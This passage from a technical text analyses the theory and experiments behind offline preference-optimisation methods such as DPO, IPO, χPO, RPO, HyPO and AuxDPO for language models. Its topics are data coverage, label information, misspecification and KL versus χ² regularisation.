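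The bound is also far too loose to predict results for real models. Counting every setting of 8 billion 16-bit parameters gives log|Π| ≈ 9×10^10, so n would have to be at least that large for the bound to be informative. The bound is still useful for showing which quantities matter and how they combine. Even this use depends on realisability, because global coverage may not be enough without it.

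### How much a preference label reveals

So far we have treated the population error as given. How quickly it falls with more data depends on the information each observation provides about the reward difference, which differs between the logistic and squared losses.

When two responses differ in implicit reward by d, the logistic loss has curvature σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is largest when the rewards are equal and close to zero when they are far apart. This curvature is also the statistical information in one Bradley–Terry label, so with N labels on the same pair, the standard error of the estimated reward difference is roughly 1/√(Nσ(d)(1 − σ(d))).

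| True reward difference | Chance that a rater prefers the better response | Curvature | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 15,000 |
| 7.3 | 99.93% | 0.00067 | 148,000 |

When the reward difference is large, nearly all raters agree, and the few dissenting labels carry most of the information about its size. This limit comes from the labels, so if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, switching from DPO to another loss can't extract more information about the difference from the same comparisons. When a numerical reward is available, as in REBEL and reward-model distillation, one exact observation gives the difference however large it is.

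Preference data sets usually contain one label per pair, so every pair looks unanimous, and DPO's gap has no finite optimum when labels are unanimous. How much this matters depends on how the model generalises. If many similar prompts compare B with A and the model fits the same gap to all of them, DPO averages the labels and fits a gap of 1. If the model is flexible enough to memorise each label, DPO instead pushes the gap in the wrong direction without limit on the 27% of prompts where the rater preferred A.

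IPO's squared loss has a finite target, so memorising a wrong label moves the policy only a limited distance in the wrong direction.

Random labelling errors also change the target, even with unlimited data. If 10% of labels are flipped, a win probability p becomes 0.1 + 0.8p, and DPO fits reward differences of 0.78 and 1.42 where the true ones are 1 and 2. The fitted difference can't exceed log 9 ≈ 2.2, however large the true one is. IPO's differences in win probability all shrink by a factor of 0.8, so its target is the same as with clean labels and β multiplied by 1.25. Flipped labels therefore keep IPO's policy closer to the reference policy without changing how it ranks responses.

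### A theorem that includes the shape of the loss

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses DPO, IPO and several related methods as one problem, that of minimising some loss on the gap between two log-ratios. Its benchmark is a policy in the class that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO with Bradley–Terry raters and π_ref as the anchor, this policy is π*.

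If the population loss of π exceeds the benchmark's by at most ε, their Theorem 3.6 gives

E_x KL(π*‖π) ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2)(Cε/c).

Here c is the curvature of the loss around the benchmark, R bounds the gap between log-ratios, and C is a coverage constant for the benchmark alone. (The lemma behind the first term gives √(2Cε/c), but this changes the bound only by a constant factor, because the second term contains √(Cε/c).) The guarantee is weak when the loss is flat, because c is in every denominator.

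This result is consistent with the need for more than single-policy coverage, because its KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in J. It averages over responses from π*, so it depends little on what the trained policy does on responses that π* rarely produces. The factor e^R is also very large for policies with extreme log-ratios. In the earlier example with one rare response, R is at least 20 and e^R exceeds 485 million, so the theorem does not rule out the failure.

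Agarwal and colleagues define C as the largest possible ratio of a model's squared error under the benchmark to its squared error under the data, after subtracting the mean error for each prompt. Unlike a ratio of probabilities, this definition accounts for generalisation. In the earlier linear example with three responses, the data compared only y₁ and y₂, but the fitted policy correctly preferred y₃. The probability ratio for y₃ is infinite, but C is only about 9 if the data contain y₁ and y₂ equally often, because the model's one free parameter ties its error on y₃ to its error on the other two.

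Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the squared loss is ideal for the final bound, since its curvature is the same everywhere. However, using squared loss on labels assumes a less plausible model of raters. With labels of ±1 and β = 1, the minimiser for one pair is a gap of 2p − 1, where p is the win probability. In the toy case, this requires a gap of 0.462 between B and A, 0.462 between C and B, and 0.762 between C and A. The first two add up to 0.924, so no policy can satisfy all three, and the benchmark in the theorem doesn't exist. They also prove a version for approximate realisability, and acknowledge that the Bradley–Terry model is more realistic. REBEL and distillation avoid this conflict because their targets are real reward differences, which always add up.

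### The summarisation experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the logistic loss and the squared loss (βh − 1)², where h is the gap between log-ratios, on TL;DR, a standard summarisation data set. They used each loss to train a 770-million-parameter T5 model that had been fine-tuned on human summaries, with either π_ref or a uniform distribution as the anchor. They tried β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and reported results for β = 0.1 with the logistic loss, where it did best, and β = 0.5 with the squared loss, where the choice made little difference. Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the summaries against those of the initial model.

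Both logistic versions improved quickly, peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared versions peaked after a similar number of steps but kept most of their improvement and performed significantly better overall. With the squared loss, anchoring to π_ref was consistently better than anchoring to the uniform distribution. With the logistic loss, the uniform version was slightly better early on and the π_ref version was much better after about 5,000 steps, by which time both had collapsed.

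At the end of training, the measured gaps and curvatures were very different:

| Loss | Anchor | Gap between log-ratios | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 0.1 | π_ref | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic, β = 0.1 | uniform | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared, β = 0.5 | π_ref | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared, β = 0.5 | uniform | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The reported curvatures match second derivatives with respect to βh. A gap of 73.2 at β = 0.1 is an implicit reward difference of 7.3, which would mean raters agree 99.93% of the time. It also means training multiplied the odds of one response over the other by about 10^32. Both losses lowered the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries, but the fall was mild with the squared loss and very steep with the logistic loss. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this fall caused the collapse in quality.

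The measurements agree with the direction the theorem predicts, but they can't confirm the size. The gaps in the table are averages over one batch, while R has to cover every response. The theorem also requires every log-probability to be at most R/4 in absolute value. For a 50-token summary in which each token has probability 0.4, R must be at least 183, and e^R is then so large that the bound is useless even for the squared loss.

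The experiment also changes two things at once. The squared loss has more curvature, and it has a finite target for h (2 at β = 0.5), which the logistic loss on single labels lacks. Either difference could explain why training remained stable. A cleaner test would keep the target policy the same and change only the loss. One model could be fitted to a reward model's win probabilities with the logistic loss, and another to the same reward model's score differences with the squared loss.

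## Can the loss be changed to tolerate missing data?

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether offline training fails because the data contain too little information or because the algorithms use it badly. Earlier theory on offline reinforcement learning suggests that the algorithms are often the cause. A pessimistic algorithm, which gives little weight to high reward estimates for responses the data barely cover, can learn a policy about as good as any the data cover. A KL penalty is too weak to have this effect, although it resembles pessimism.

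### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Suppose π_ref assigns probability q to a response. A policy that always gives this response has a KL penalty of β log(1/q), which grows slowly as q shrinks. The possible reward error grows much faster. If the mean squared error under π_ref is ε, the error on this response can be as large as √(ε/q). In the earlier example with q = 1/160,000 and ε = 0.0025, the error was 20 and the KL divergence only 12, so at β = 1 the error added more to the fitted policy's objective than the KL penalty subtracted.

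An example from Huang and colleagues shows that raising β doesn't solve the problem. The data contain n pairs of responses to a single prompt, drawn from π_ref. Response S has probability 1/2 and a reward of 0.5. Responses D and E each have probability 1/(2n), and the remaining probability goes to F, which has a reward of 0. Under the model class, either D has reward 1 and E has reward 0, or the reverse.

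Suppose D is the good one. With n = 100, there is a 13% chance that the data contain neither D nor E. Both reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and training may select the wrong one. No algorithm could discover that D is best, but a sensible one should still do about as well as always answering S. This table gives the policies that maximise the wrong reward at n = 100, first with the KL penalty alone and then with an added χ² penalty:

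| β | KL only: π(S) | KL only: π(E) | KL only: average true reward | With χ²: π(S) | With χ²: π(E) | With χ²: average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.949 | 0.051 | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 0.402 | 0.596 | 0.201 | 0.934 | 0.029 | 0.467 |
| 0.2 | 0.831 | 0.101 | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.017 | 0.393 |

The untrained reference policy averages 0.255, so KL-regularised training at β = 0.1 is worse than no training. At β = 0.2 the KL penalty controls E but also keeps more probability on F. The best β gives about 0.42 with the KL penalty alone and 0.48 with both penalties. As n grows, the gap to 0.5 shrinks like 1/√n with both penalties. Huang and colleagues find that it shrinks exponentially more slowly for DPO.

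At β = 0.1, DPO also makes S and F, the only responses in the data, less likely than they were under π_ref. Here both probabilities fall because DPO extrapolates wrongly to responses outside the data. With the χ² penalty, S becomes more likely.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), the method of Huang and colleagues, replaces the KL penalty β KL(π‖π_ref) with

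β [½ χ²(π‖π_ref) + KL(π‖π_ref)].

The χ² divergence suits this purpose because it limits how much the average reward error can change between π_ref and π. If the error has variance ε under π_ref, the two averages differ by at most √((1 + χ²)ε). This bound grows with the square root of 1 + χ², while the penalty grows linearly, so subtracting a penalty of (β/2)(1 + χ²) from the difference leaves at most ε/(2β), however far π moves from π_ref. KL gives no such bound, because a policy with a modest KL divergence from π_ref can have an enormous χ² divergence.

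The KL term remains because the optimal policy under a pure χ² penalty can have some probabilities of exactly zero, and the equation linking reward to policy then no longer holds. Any positive weight on the KL term prevents this, and Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for every weight between 0 and 1.

Write ρ(y) for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero gives

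β[ρ(y) + log ρ(y)] = r(x,y) − c(x),

where c(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It cancels between two responses to the same prompt, just as β log Z(x) does in DPO. With φ(ρ) = ρ + log ρ, the loss is

L_χPO = −log σ( clip[ βφ(ρ(y_w)) − βφ(ρ(y_l)) ] ).

The only changes from DPO are the clipping and the extra ρ beside the logarithm. The clipping keeps the gap between −2R_max and 2R_max, where rewards lie between 0 and R_max. It also helps with unanimous labels, since the loss stops decreasing once the gap reaches 2R_max.

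The new target is π_ref(y|x) W₀(exp[(r(x,y) − c(x))/β]), which has the same Lambert-W form that a wrong baseline produced in the single-response losses. Its ratio to π_ref is at most of order 1 + R_max/β, whereas the ratio for π* can be as large as exp(R_max/β). In the earlier rare-response example, the reward error of 20 would raise the response's probability to about 0.011% instead of 99.97%.

χPO is biased away from π* even with perfect data. In the toy case at β = 1, its target is (0.351, 0.472, 0.177), which gives C a little over half the probability it has under π* and lowers J from 0.844 to 0.771.

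### What the guarantee covers

Huang and colleagues measure success by plain average reward, without a KL penalty. Call this G(π), and let π° be any policy we might want to compete with. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G(π°) − G(π̂) ≲ V e^(2R_max) √(C° L/n) + βC° + V² e^(4R_max) L/(βn),

where L = log(|Π|/δ), |Π| is the number of policies in the class, n is the number of labelled pairs, and C° = 1 + χ²(π°‖π_ref). The middle term is the bias from the penalty, and the last is the error that the policy can still exploit. Only the coverage of π° appears. Since C° = 1 for π_ref itself, the trained policy can't be much worse than the starting model once n is large.

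The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry raters, pairs sampled from π_ref, and a class that contains the new target. It also assumes that, for every policy in the class and every pair of responses, the gap between the two values of βφ(ρ) is at most V. This last assumption limits the ratio to π_ref to about V/β for the whole class. Huang and colleagues argue that this doesn't assume the problem away, because the χPO target satisfies the limit automatically, so we could discard every policy that violates it without losing the target. No useful limit of this kind is possible for DPO, because the class would have to contain π*, whose ratios can be exponential in R_max/β.

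But we can discard policies only in theory, and the clipping in the loss acts only on pairs in the data. In the data set with only A and B, the χPO loss fixes φ(ρ(B)) − φ(ρ(A)) and leaves π(C) free, just as DPO does. If we could enforce a maximum gap of 4, twice the reward range, on every pair, including those with C, π(C) could be at most about 0.30 under χPO and 0.77 under DPO.

Developers also have to choose β. The best value depends on C°, which they don't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. Setting β proportional to 1/√n works for every π° at once, but the bound then contains C° instead of √C°. Huang and colleagues also analyse a two-stage version that fits a reward model and then optimises it with a χ² penalty, which removes the dependence on V.

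If raters don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the goal becomes a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that it is not enough for the data to cover one such policy. They construct two preference models that cannot be distinguished with any amount of data, even though the data cover an unbeaten policy for each within a factor of two. Every algorithm therefore has an error on at least one of the models that more data does not reduce.

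### The summarisation test of χPO

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, starting from a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives mean win rates over three seeds, with standard errors:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
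| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

χPO is much less sensitive to a small β or too many passes, but its best result is not significantly better than DPO's. Comparing the methods at equal β also favours χPO, because its total penalty is stronger at the same β, and its measured KL divergence from π_ref was indeed much lower. These runs support the claim of robustness on one small model. They don't show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO.

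### Adding a likelihood term

A simpler change keeps the DPO loss and adds ordinary supervised training on good responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call this regularised preference optimisation (RPO):

L_RPO = L_DPO − ηβ E_{y∼π_base} log π(y|x).

The baseline distribution π_base can be any distribution that the data cover. In their experiments it is the distribution of preferred responses.

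On the data set with only A and B, this term determines the probability of C. If π(C) = c and the probabilities of A and B are fixed fractions of the remaining 1 − c, the DPO loss doesn't depend on c, and the likelihood term equals −ηβ log(1 − c) plus a constant. The likelihood term is smallest at c = 0, so any positive weight, however small, drives C's probability towards zero.

The weight does affect the split between A and B. With many Bradley–Terry labels, B is preferred 73% of the time, and the likelihood term pulls B's share towards that figure. With ηβ = 0.1 and β = 1 in the DPO loss, the share rises only from 0.685 to 0.690.

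Whether removing C helps depends on its unknown reward. The resulting policy has J ≈ 0.462. If C's reward is 2, as in the original toy case, this is worse than the untrained policy's J = 0.6. If C's reward is −2, the untrained policy has J = 0.2, so training helps. Pessimism avoids the possible loss from C but also rules out the possible gain.

### The likelihood term as an adversarial reward choice

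Liu and colleagues derive RPO from a game. The policy tries to maximise its reward, while an imagined opponent picks the reward function from those that fit the labels reasonably well:

max_π min_r { η E[r(x,y) − r(x,y⁰)] − ηβ KL(π‖π_ref) + L_labels(r) }.

Here y is sampled from π, y⁰ is sampled from π_base, and L_labels is the Bradley–Terry loss. No label involves C, so the opponent can lower r(C) without worsening the fit, and a policy that relies on C will do badly.

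Solving this game directly would be hard, but we can sometimes reverse the order of the two players. If r is chosen first, the best policy against it is π_r = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z_r, with value β log Z_r. The part of the objective multiplied by η is then β log Z_r(x) − r(x,y⁰), which equals −β log[π_r(y⁰|x)/π_ref(y⁰|x)]. Since π_ref is fixed, this is the likelihood term −β log π_r(y⁰|x) plus a constant. Writing r in terms of π_r, as usual, turns the label loss into the DPO loss.

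Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall G(π°) − G(π̂) shrinks like 1/√N for N labelled pairs when β is set to 1/√N and η is proportional to 1/√N. The constant grows with the square of a coverage coefficient for π° alone, with e^(2R) when rewards lie between 0 and R, and with KL(π°‖π_ref). The theorem assumes that the reward class contains the true reward.

Reversing the order of the players requires a further assumption, which holds if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains all weighted averages of any two of its reward functions. The example with S, D, E and F shows why this matters. Its two reward functions lead to policies that agree on the probability of S and on the probability of F. If the data contain only S and F, the DPO loss and the likelihood term are the same for both policies, so RPO may still choose the wrong one.

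The likelihood term would select the average of the two reward functions, which gives D and E 0.5 each, if that average were also a candidate. It fits the same labels equally well, and at n = 100 and β = 0.1 its policy gives S a probability of 0.974.

Huang and colleagues prove that DPO combined with a likelihood term has no single-policy guarantee without a convex class of reward functions. They consider convexity unrealistic for language models. A network with a fixed architecture may be able to represent two reward functions but not their average.

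The likelihood term also does nothing about unanimous labels. In a three-response example from Liu and colleagues, a single label favours the first response, and RPO always gives that response. This is correct in the example, but if the label were a mistake, RPO would always give the wrong response. The theorem bounds rewards, which rules out the infinite reward gap behind this behaviour, but the practical loss has no such bound.

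### How well RPO did in practice

Liu and colleagues trained two chat models of about 7 billion parameters, with η = 0.005 and the other settings the same as for DPO. GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO on 56% and 54% of 150 held-out prompts. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so neither result on its own clearly shows that RPO is better.

| Model series | Method | MT-Bench, out of 10 | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate |
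|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr beta | DPO | 7.28 | 21.2% |
| Zephyr beta | RPO | 7.38 | 23.3% |
| Zephyr gemma | DPO | 7.69 | 15.4% |
| Zephyr gemma | RPO | 7.92 | 15.5% |

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0 are chat benchmarks scored by GPT-4 models. All the differences favour RPO, but most are small. RPO also kept the log-probabilities of preferred responses higher than DPO did, but its extra term directly trains for this, so the result is little evidence of better quality.

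### Shifting the baseline by a constant

When numerical rewards are available, a likelihood term needs no separate loss. The group-mean update from the single-response methods multiplies ∇log π(y|x) by g(y) − ḡ, where g is the reward minus the implicit reward and ḡ is its mean. Lowering the baseline by a constant δ > 0 gives

E_μ[(g(y) − ḡ + δ)∇log π(y|x)] = E_μ[(g(y) − ḡ)∇log π(y|x)] + δ E_μ[∇log π(y|x)].

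The last term is the gradient of the data's average log-likelihood, so the shift amounts to supervised training on every sampled response, with weight δ. On-policy, the shift does not change the expected update.

Cao and colleagues use this decomposition to analyse a version of asymmetric REINFORCE (AsymRE) with an added KL term. Arnal and colleagues introduced AsymRE in 2025 with plain rewards and a constant baseline. They suggested a heuristic reason for it, that another model's failures are less worth learning from than its successes.

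The shift also has an exact effect on the target. If the model can adjust every response separately, the update vanishes when

g(y) − ḡ + δ = δ π(y|x)/μ(y|x).

This is the condition for maximising

E_π r − β KL(π‖π_ref) − (δ/2) χ²(π‖μ).

So the constant shift adds a χ² penalty, measured from the sampling distribution μ rather than the reference policy. If μ = π_ref and δ = β, the target is exactly χPO's. In the toy case with β = 1 and data from π_ref, a shift of 0.1 lowers C's probability from 0.318 to 0.279, and a shift of 1 lowers it to 0.177. If μ never produces C, the penalty is infinite unless π(C) = 0, which matches the likelihood term's effect on the data with only A and B.

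Theorem 5 of Cao and colleagues gives the shifted update a single-policy guarantee. With probability at least 1 − ζ, its minimiser satisfies

J(π°) − J(π̂) ≲ [Σ_h χ²_h(π°‖μ) + (H + B)² log(N/ζ)] / √n,

where n is the number of prompts, H is the number of tokens, χ²_h compares the distributions at token position h, and N measures the size of the policy class. Only the comparison policy π° needs coverage, whereas the unshifted update needed coverage of every policy in the class. Unlike the guarantees for χPO and RPO, this one concerns the KL-regularised objective J.

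The theorem sets δ = (m − 1)/(2m√n) for n prompts with m responses each. With 10,000 prompts and eight responses each, δ is about 0.0044. The bias vanishes as the data grow, but developers with a fixed data set have to choose δ as well as β.

The proof keeps the assumptions of realisability, deterministic transitions and log-ratios bounded by B/β. It adds a closure assumption that, for any two policies π₁ and π₂ in the class and any α between 0 and 1, the class also contains the policy proportional to π₁^α π₂^(1−α). Taking logarithms shows that this policy's implicit reward is, up to a constant, a weighted average of those of π₁ and π₂. The set of implicit rewards is therefore convex, which allows Cao and colleagues to reverse the players in a similar game.

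A model with a separate score for every response satisfies the closure assumption, but a neural network may not, because averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't average their log-probabilities. The two-policy class in the example with S, D, E and F violates the assumption, and the shifted update has the same tie there as RPO. Sakhi and colleagues had stable runs with a lowered baseline, which suggests that such shifts can help in practice, but those runs don't test the assumption.

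### HyPO: measuring the KL penalty on fresh responses

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), from Song and colleagues, keeps the preference data fixed but lets the policy generate text during training. Its loss is

L_HyPO = L_DPO + λ KL(π‖π_ref).

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs and samples new responses from the current policy to estimate the gradient of the KL term. The new responses need no labels or reward scores, so HyPO avoids PPO's reward model and critic. Unlike DPO, however, it must generate text during training, and developers have an additional setting, λ, to tune.

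Song and colleagues start from the constraint KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β, which holds in ordinary RLHF when the reward model is bounded. They replace it with a penalty because R′ is unknown in practice. For λ > 0, HyPO's minimiser has a smaller KL divergence from π_ref than π* does, so HyPO doesn't target π* even with unlimited data.

On the data with only A and B, a small λ selects the policy closest to π_ref among those with the right ratio of B to A. That policy is (0.280, 0.609, 0.111), so C stays close to its original probability instead of disappearing:

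| Policy | π(C) | J if C's reward is 2 | J if C's reward is −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained π_ref | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| DPO with a small likelihood term | 0 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| HyPO with a small λ | 0.111 | 0.726 | 0.282 |

HyPO improves on the reference policy in both cases, while the likelihood term does better in the worse case. But HyPO's advantage here depends on π_ref giving C a sensible probability, since the data contain no information about C.

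HyPO's guarantee relies on KL-ball coverage, so it is also weaker than one that needs only single-policy coverage. Fresh samples would quickly reveal a policy that gives a bad response 99.97% of the time, but a batch could easily miss a response with a probability of one in a thousand, even if that probability were far higher than under π_ref.

The experiments date from 2024 and use models that are now old. On TL;DR, Song and colleagues trained Pythia models for one pass over the preference data, with GPT-4 as the judge:

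| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO reduced the divergence substantially, but it remained large, and HyPO's win rates were below published PPO results for the same task. When training of the larger model continued for five passes, HyPO's divergence stayed lower than DPO's.

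They also fine-tuned the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on a general chat data set. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell slightly from 74.9% to 73.6% with DPO and 73.8% with HyPO.

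## What if the model cannot represent the target policy?

Many of the guarantees so far assume realisability, meaning that the model class contains π*. Without it, reducing errors on some responses can require larger errors on others, and the sampling distribution μ determines which errors matter most. The best-fitting policy can therefore depend on how developers chose the responses, even with unlimited data. Agarwal and colleagues note that realisability removes this dependence.

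Zhang points out that two methods with the same target π* can choose different policies from a restricted class. Maximising J and regressing on single responses with the exact normaliser solve these problems:

maximising J: minimise E_{y∼π}[ log(π/π*) ] = KL(π‖π*),

regression: minimise E_{y∼μ}[ log²(π/π*) ].

When π is close to π*, the KL divergence between them is approximately half the average of log²(π/π*) over responses sampled from π*. If the policy class almost contains π* and the data come from a distribution close to π*, the two methods should therefore nearly agree, but otherwise they may not.

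### A model that cannot tell A from C

Suppose the toy model sees the same features in A and C, so it has to multiply their probabilities by the same factor. Every policy it can express makes A five times as likely as C, as π_ref does, and the only free parameter is the probability of B. The target π* = (0.215, 0.467, 0.318) is out of reach because it makes C more likely than A. At β = 1, the two methods choose these policies:

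| Method | Sampling distribution μ | Policy (A, B, C) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise J | not applicable | (0.363, 0.565, 0.073) | 0.655 |
| Regression | π_ref | (0.335, 0.598, 0.067) | 0.653 |
| Regression | uniform | (0.508, 0.391, 0.102) | 0.594 |
| Regression | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.697, 0.163, 0.139) | 0.310 |

The untrained policy has J = 0.6, so the last two regressions make it worse. In the last row most of the data are C, and the regression raises C's probability. The model can only do this by raising A's probability by the same factor, and A's starts five times as high as C's. The average reward falls from 0.6 to 0.44, even though the normaliser is exact, the data are unlimited, and every response makes up at least 10% of them.

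Pairwise losses have the same weakness. This model gives A and C equal log-ratios, so it has a single gap d for both B against A and B against C, while the reward differences are 1 and −1. If the two comparisons make up shares w_AB and w_BC of the data, the squared loss is

w_AB (d − 1)² + w_BC (d + 1)² + constant,

and its minimum is at d = (w_AB − w_BC)/(w_AB + w_BC). Maximising J gives d = 2/3. Regression gives the same answer if both responses come from π_ref, because A–B pairs are then five times as common as B–C pairs. If the two comparisons are equally common, d = 0 and training leaves π_ref unchanged. If B–C pairs are more common, training makes B less likely.

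### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe DPO geometrically. Think of a reward function as one point in a space with a dimension for every prompt and response. The implicit rewards of a model with d parameters form a surface of at most d dimensions in this much larger space, and the true reward usually lies off the surface. They prove that exact DPO picks the point on the surface that minimises

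Σ n(y,y′) KL( P_r(y ≻ y′) ‖ P_π(y ≻ y′) ).

Here n(y,y′) is the number of comparisons between y and y′, P_r is the raters' preference probability, and P_π is the probability that the policy's implicit reward predicts. If the surface contains the true reward, the sum can reach zero whatever the counts are. If it doesn't, the counts determine which policy DPO learns.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, a uniform π_ref, and policies proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1). The model can raise the probability of the first response only by lowering that of the second, the highest-reward response. The data contain 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and five of each other pair, with exact Bradley–Terry win rates. Since the first response usually beats the third, those 50 comparisons push θ up.

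| Policy | θ | Probabilities | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 |
| DPO, 5, 5 and 50 comparisons | 0.40 | (0.47, 0.21, 0.32) | 0.895 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | −0.43 | (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either data set | −0.50 | (0.19, 0.51, 0.30) | 1.20 |
| Maximiser of J at β = 1 | −0.995 | (0.09, 0.66, 0.25) | 1.42 |

The last row is a direct calculation, and the others are results from Gopalan and colleagues. They don't state β, but their DPO figures match β = 1. With the unbalanced data, exact DPO lowers the average reward and makes the best response the least likely. A squared loss on exact reward differences with the same counts also gives θ = 0.4, so preference labels aren't the cause.

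The uniform π_ref gives every response a probability of 1/3, so global coverage holds with a constant of 3. Gopalan and colleagues correctly conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to find the optimal policy. Their example doesn't contradict the theorem of Song and colleagues, which also assumes that the implicit reward is accurate on average under π_ref. In the example, its mean squared error is 1.04, even after the best constant shift. The example improves on the earlier counterexamples in one respect, because DPO actually selects the bad policy. The earlier ones showed only that a bad policy could satisfy the theorem's error condition.

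The failure depends on the unbalanced counts. Independent draws from the uniform π_ref would make the three comparisons equally common, and DPO would then raise the reward. There is a general reason for this. For a small parameter change Δ, the log-ratio is approximately Δ·∇log π. If we substitute this into the squared loss on reward differences, with both responses drawn from π_ref, the minimum satisfies

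β F Δ = E_{y∼π_ref}[ r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x) ],

where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π times its transpose. Gopalan and colleagues derive the same equation for maximising J when β is large, and note that it is a natural policy gradient step. So squared regression on pairs from π_ref agrees with maximising J to first order, even when the model is misspecified. The logistic loss adds a distortion of its own, which is why DPO gives −0.43 on balanced data where the squared loss gives −0.5. But the larger danger comes from pairs with frequencies that π_ref would not produce, for example when developers reuse another model's data or keep only the best and worst of several responses.

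### AuxDPO

The equation for Δ also suggests a repair. The reward affects the step only through its average product with ∇log π. Two rewards therefore lead to the same step if their difference δ satisfies

E_{y∼π_ref}[ δ(x,y) ∇log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds such an offset δ to the implicit reward and fits δ jointly with the policy. The offset absorbs the part of the reward that the policy cannot express, so this part no longer distorts the policy's parameters.

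In their example, the constraint requires the first two responses to have equal offsets. Only θ can then account for the reward difference between them, so 2θ = −1 at β = 1, and θ = −0.5 for any positive counts. The third response is accounted for by δ. This value of θ is only about halfway to the maximiser of J at β = 1, because the derivation assumes a large β. AuxDPO achieves J = 1.121, compared with 1 for the untrained policy and a maximum of 1.154.

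The practical loss has one offset for each stored response:

L_AuxDPO = −log σ(βh_π(y_w,y_l) + δ_w − δ_l) + λ ‖average of δ ∇log π_ref‖².

The theory considers all possible responses, so there are far more offsets than parameters, and many non-zero choices of δ satisfy the constraint. A training batch has only a few offsets, but the constraint still contains one equation for each of up to 8 billion parameters. Unless the gradients of the responses are linearly dependent, only δ = 0 satisfies every equation, which turns AuxDPO back into DPO. The implementation avoids this by adding a small term that favours larger offsets, so it's unclear how much of the practical benefit comes from the mechanism in the theory.

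Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B on either MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects, or UltraFeedback, a general preference data set. In the MMLU-Pro training data, correct answers were preferred to incorrect ones. After training on either data set, they measured the accuracy of the model's generated answers on MMLU-Pro. DPOP is DPO with an added penalty that encourages a higher likelihood for preferred responses.

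| Method | Trained on MMLU-Pro | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.6% | 27.1% |
| IPO | 47.2% | 31.7% |
| DPOP | 48.3% | 32.6% |
| AuxDPO | 52.0% | 39.3% |

The original model scored 25.4%. A separate experiment compared AuxDPO with DPO when training between 25% and 100% of the transformer blocks, only the last block, or only small adapters inside that block. AuxDPO often beat DPO at equal capacity and did significantly better in the two most restricted settings.

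These results support AuxDPO as a method more than they support misspecification as the explanation. If limited capacity caused DPO's disadvantage, full fine-tuning should mostly remove it, but in the table AuxDPO still leads by 12 percentage points after full fine-tuning on UltraFeedback. Either the full model is still badly misspecified, or the offsets help for another reason, such as limiting how much any single label can move the policy. The experiments also measure accuracy rather than J.

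### When the reward is easier to represent than the policy

Two-stage RLHF uses separate models for the reward and the policy, so either one can be too restricted. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare it with DPO under exact optimisation and unlimited data. The toy case shows the main possibilities. Let the three pairs be equally common, and let a restricted model be one that has to treat A and C alike. The resulting values of J at β = 1 are:

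| Restricted model | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Policy only | 0.655 | 0.600 |
| Reward model only | 0.600 | 0.844 |
| Both | 0.600 | 0.600 |

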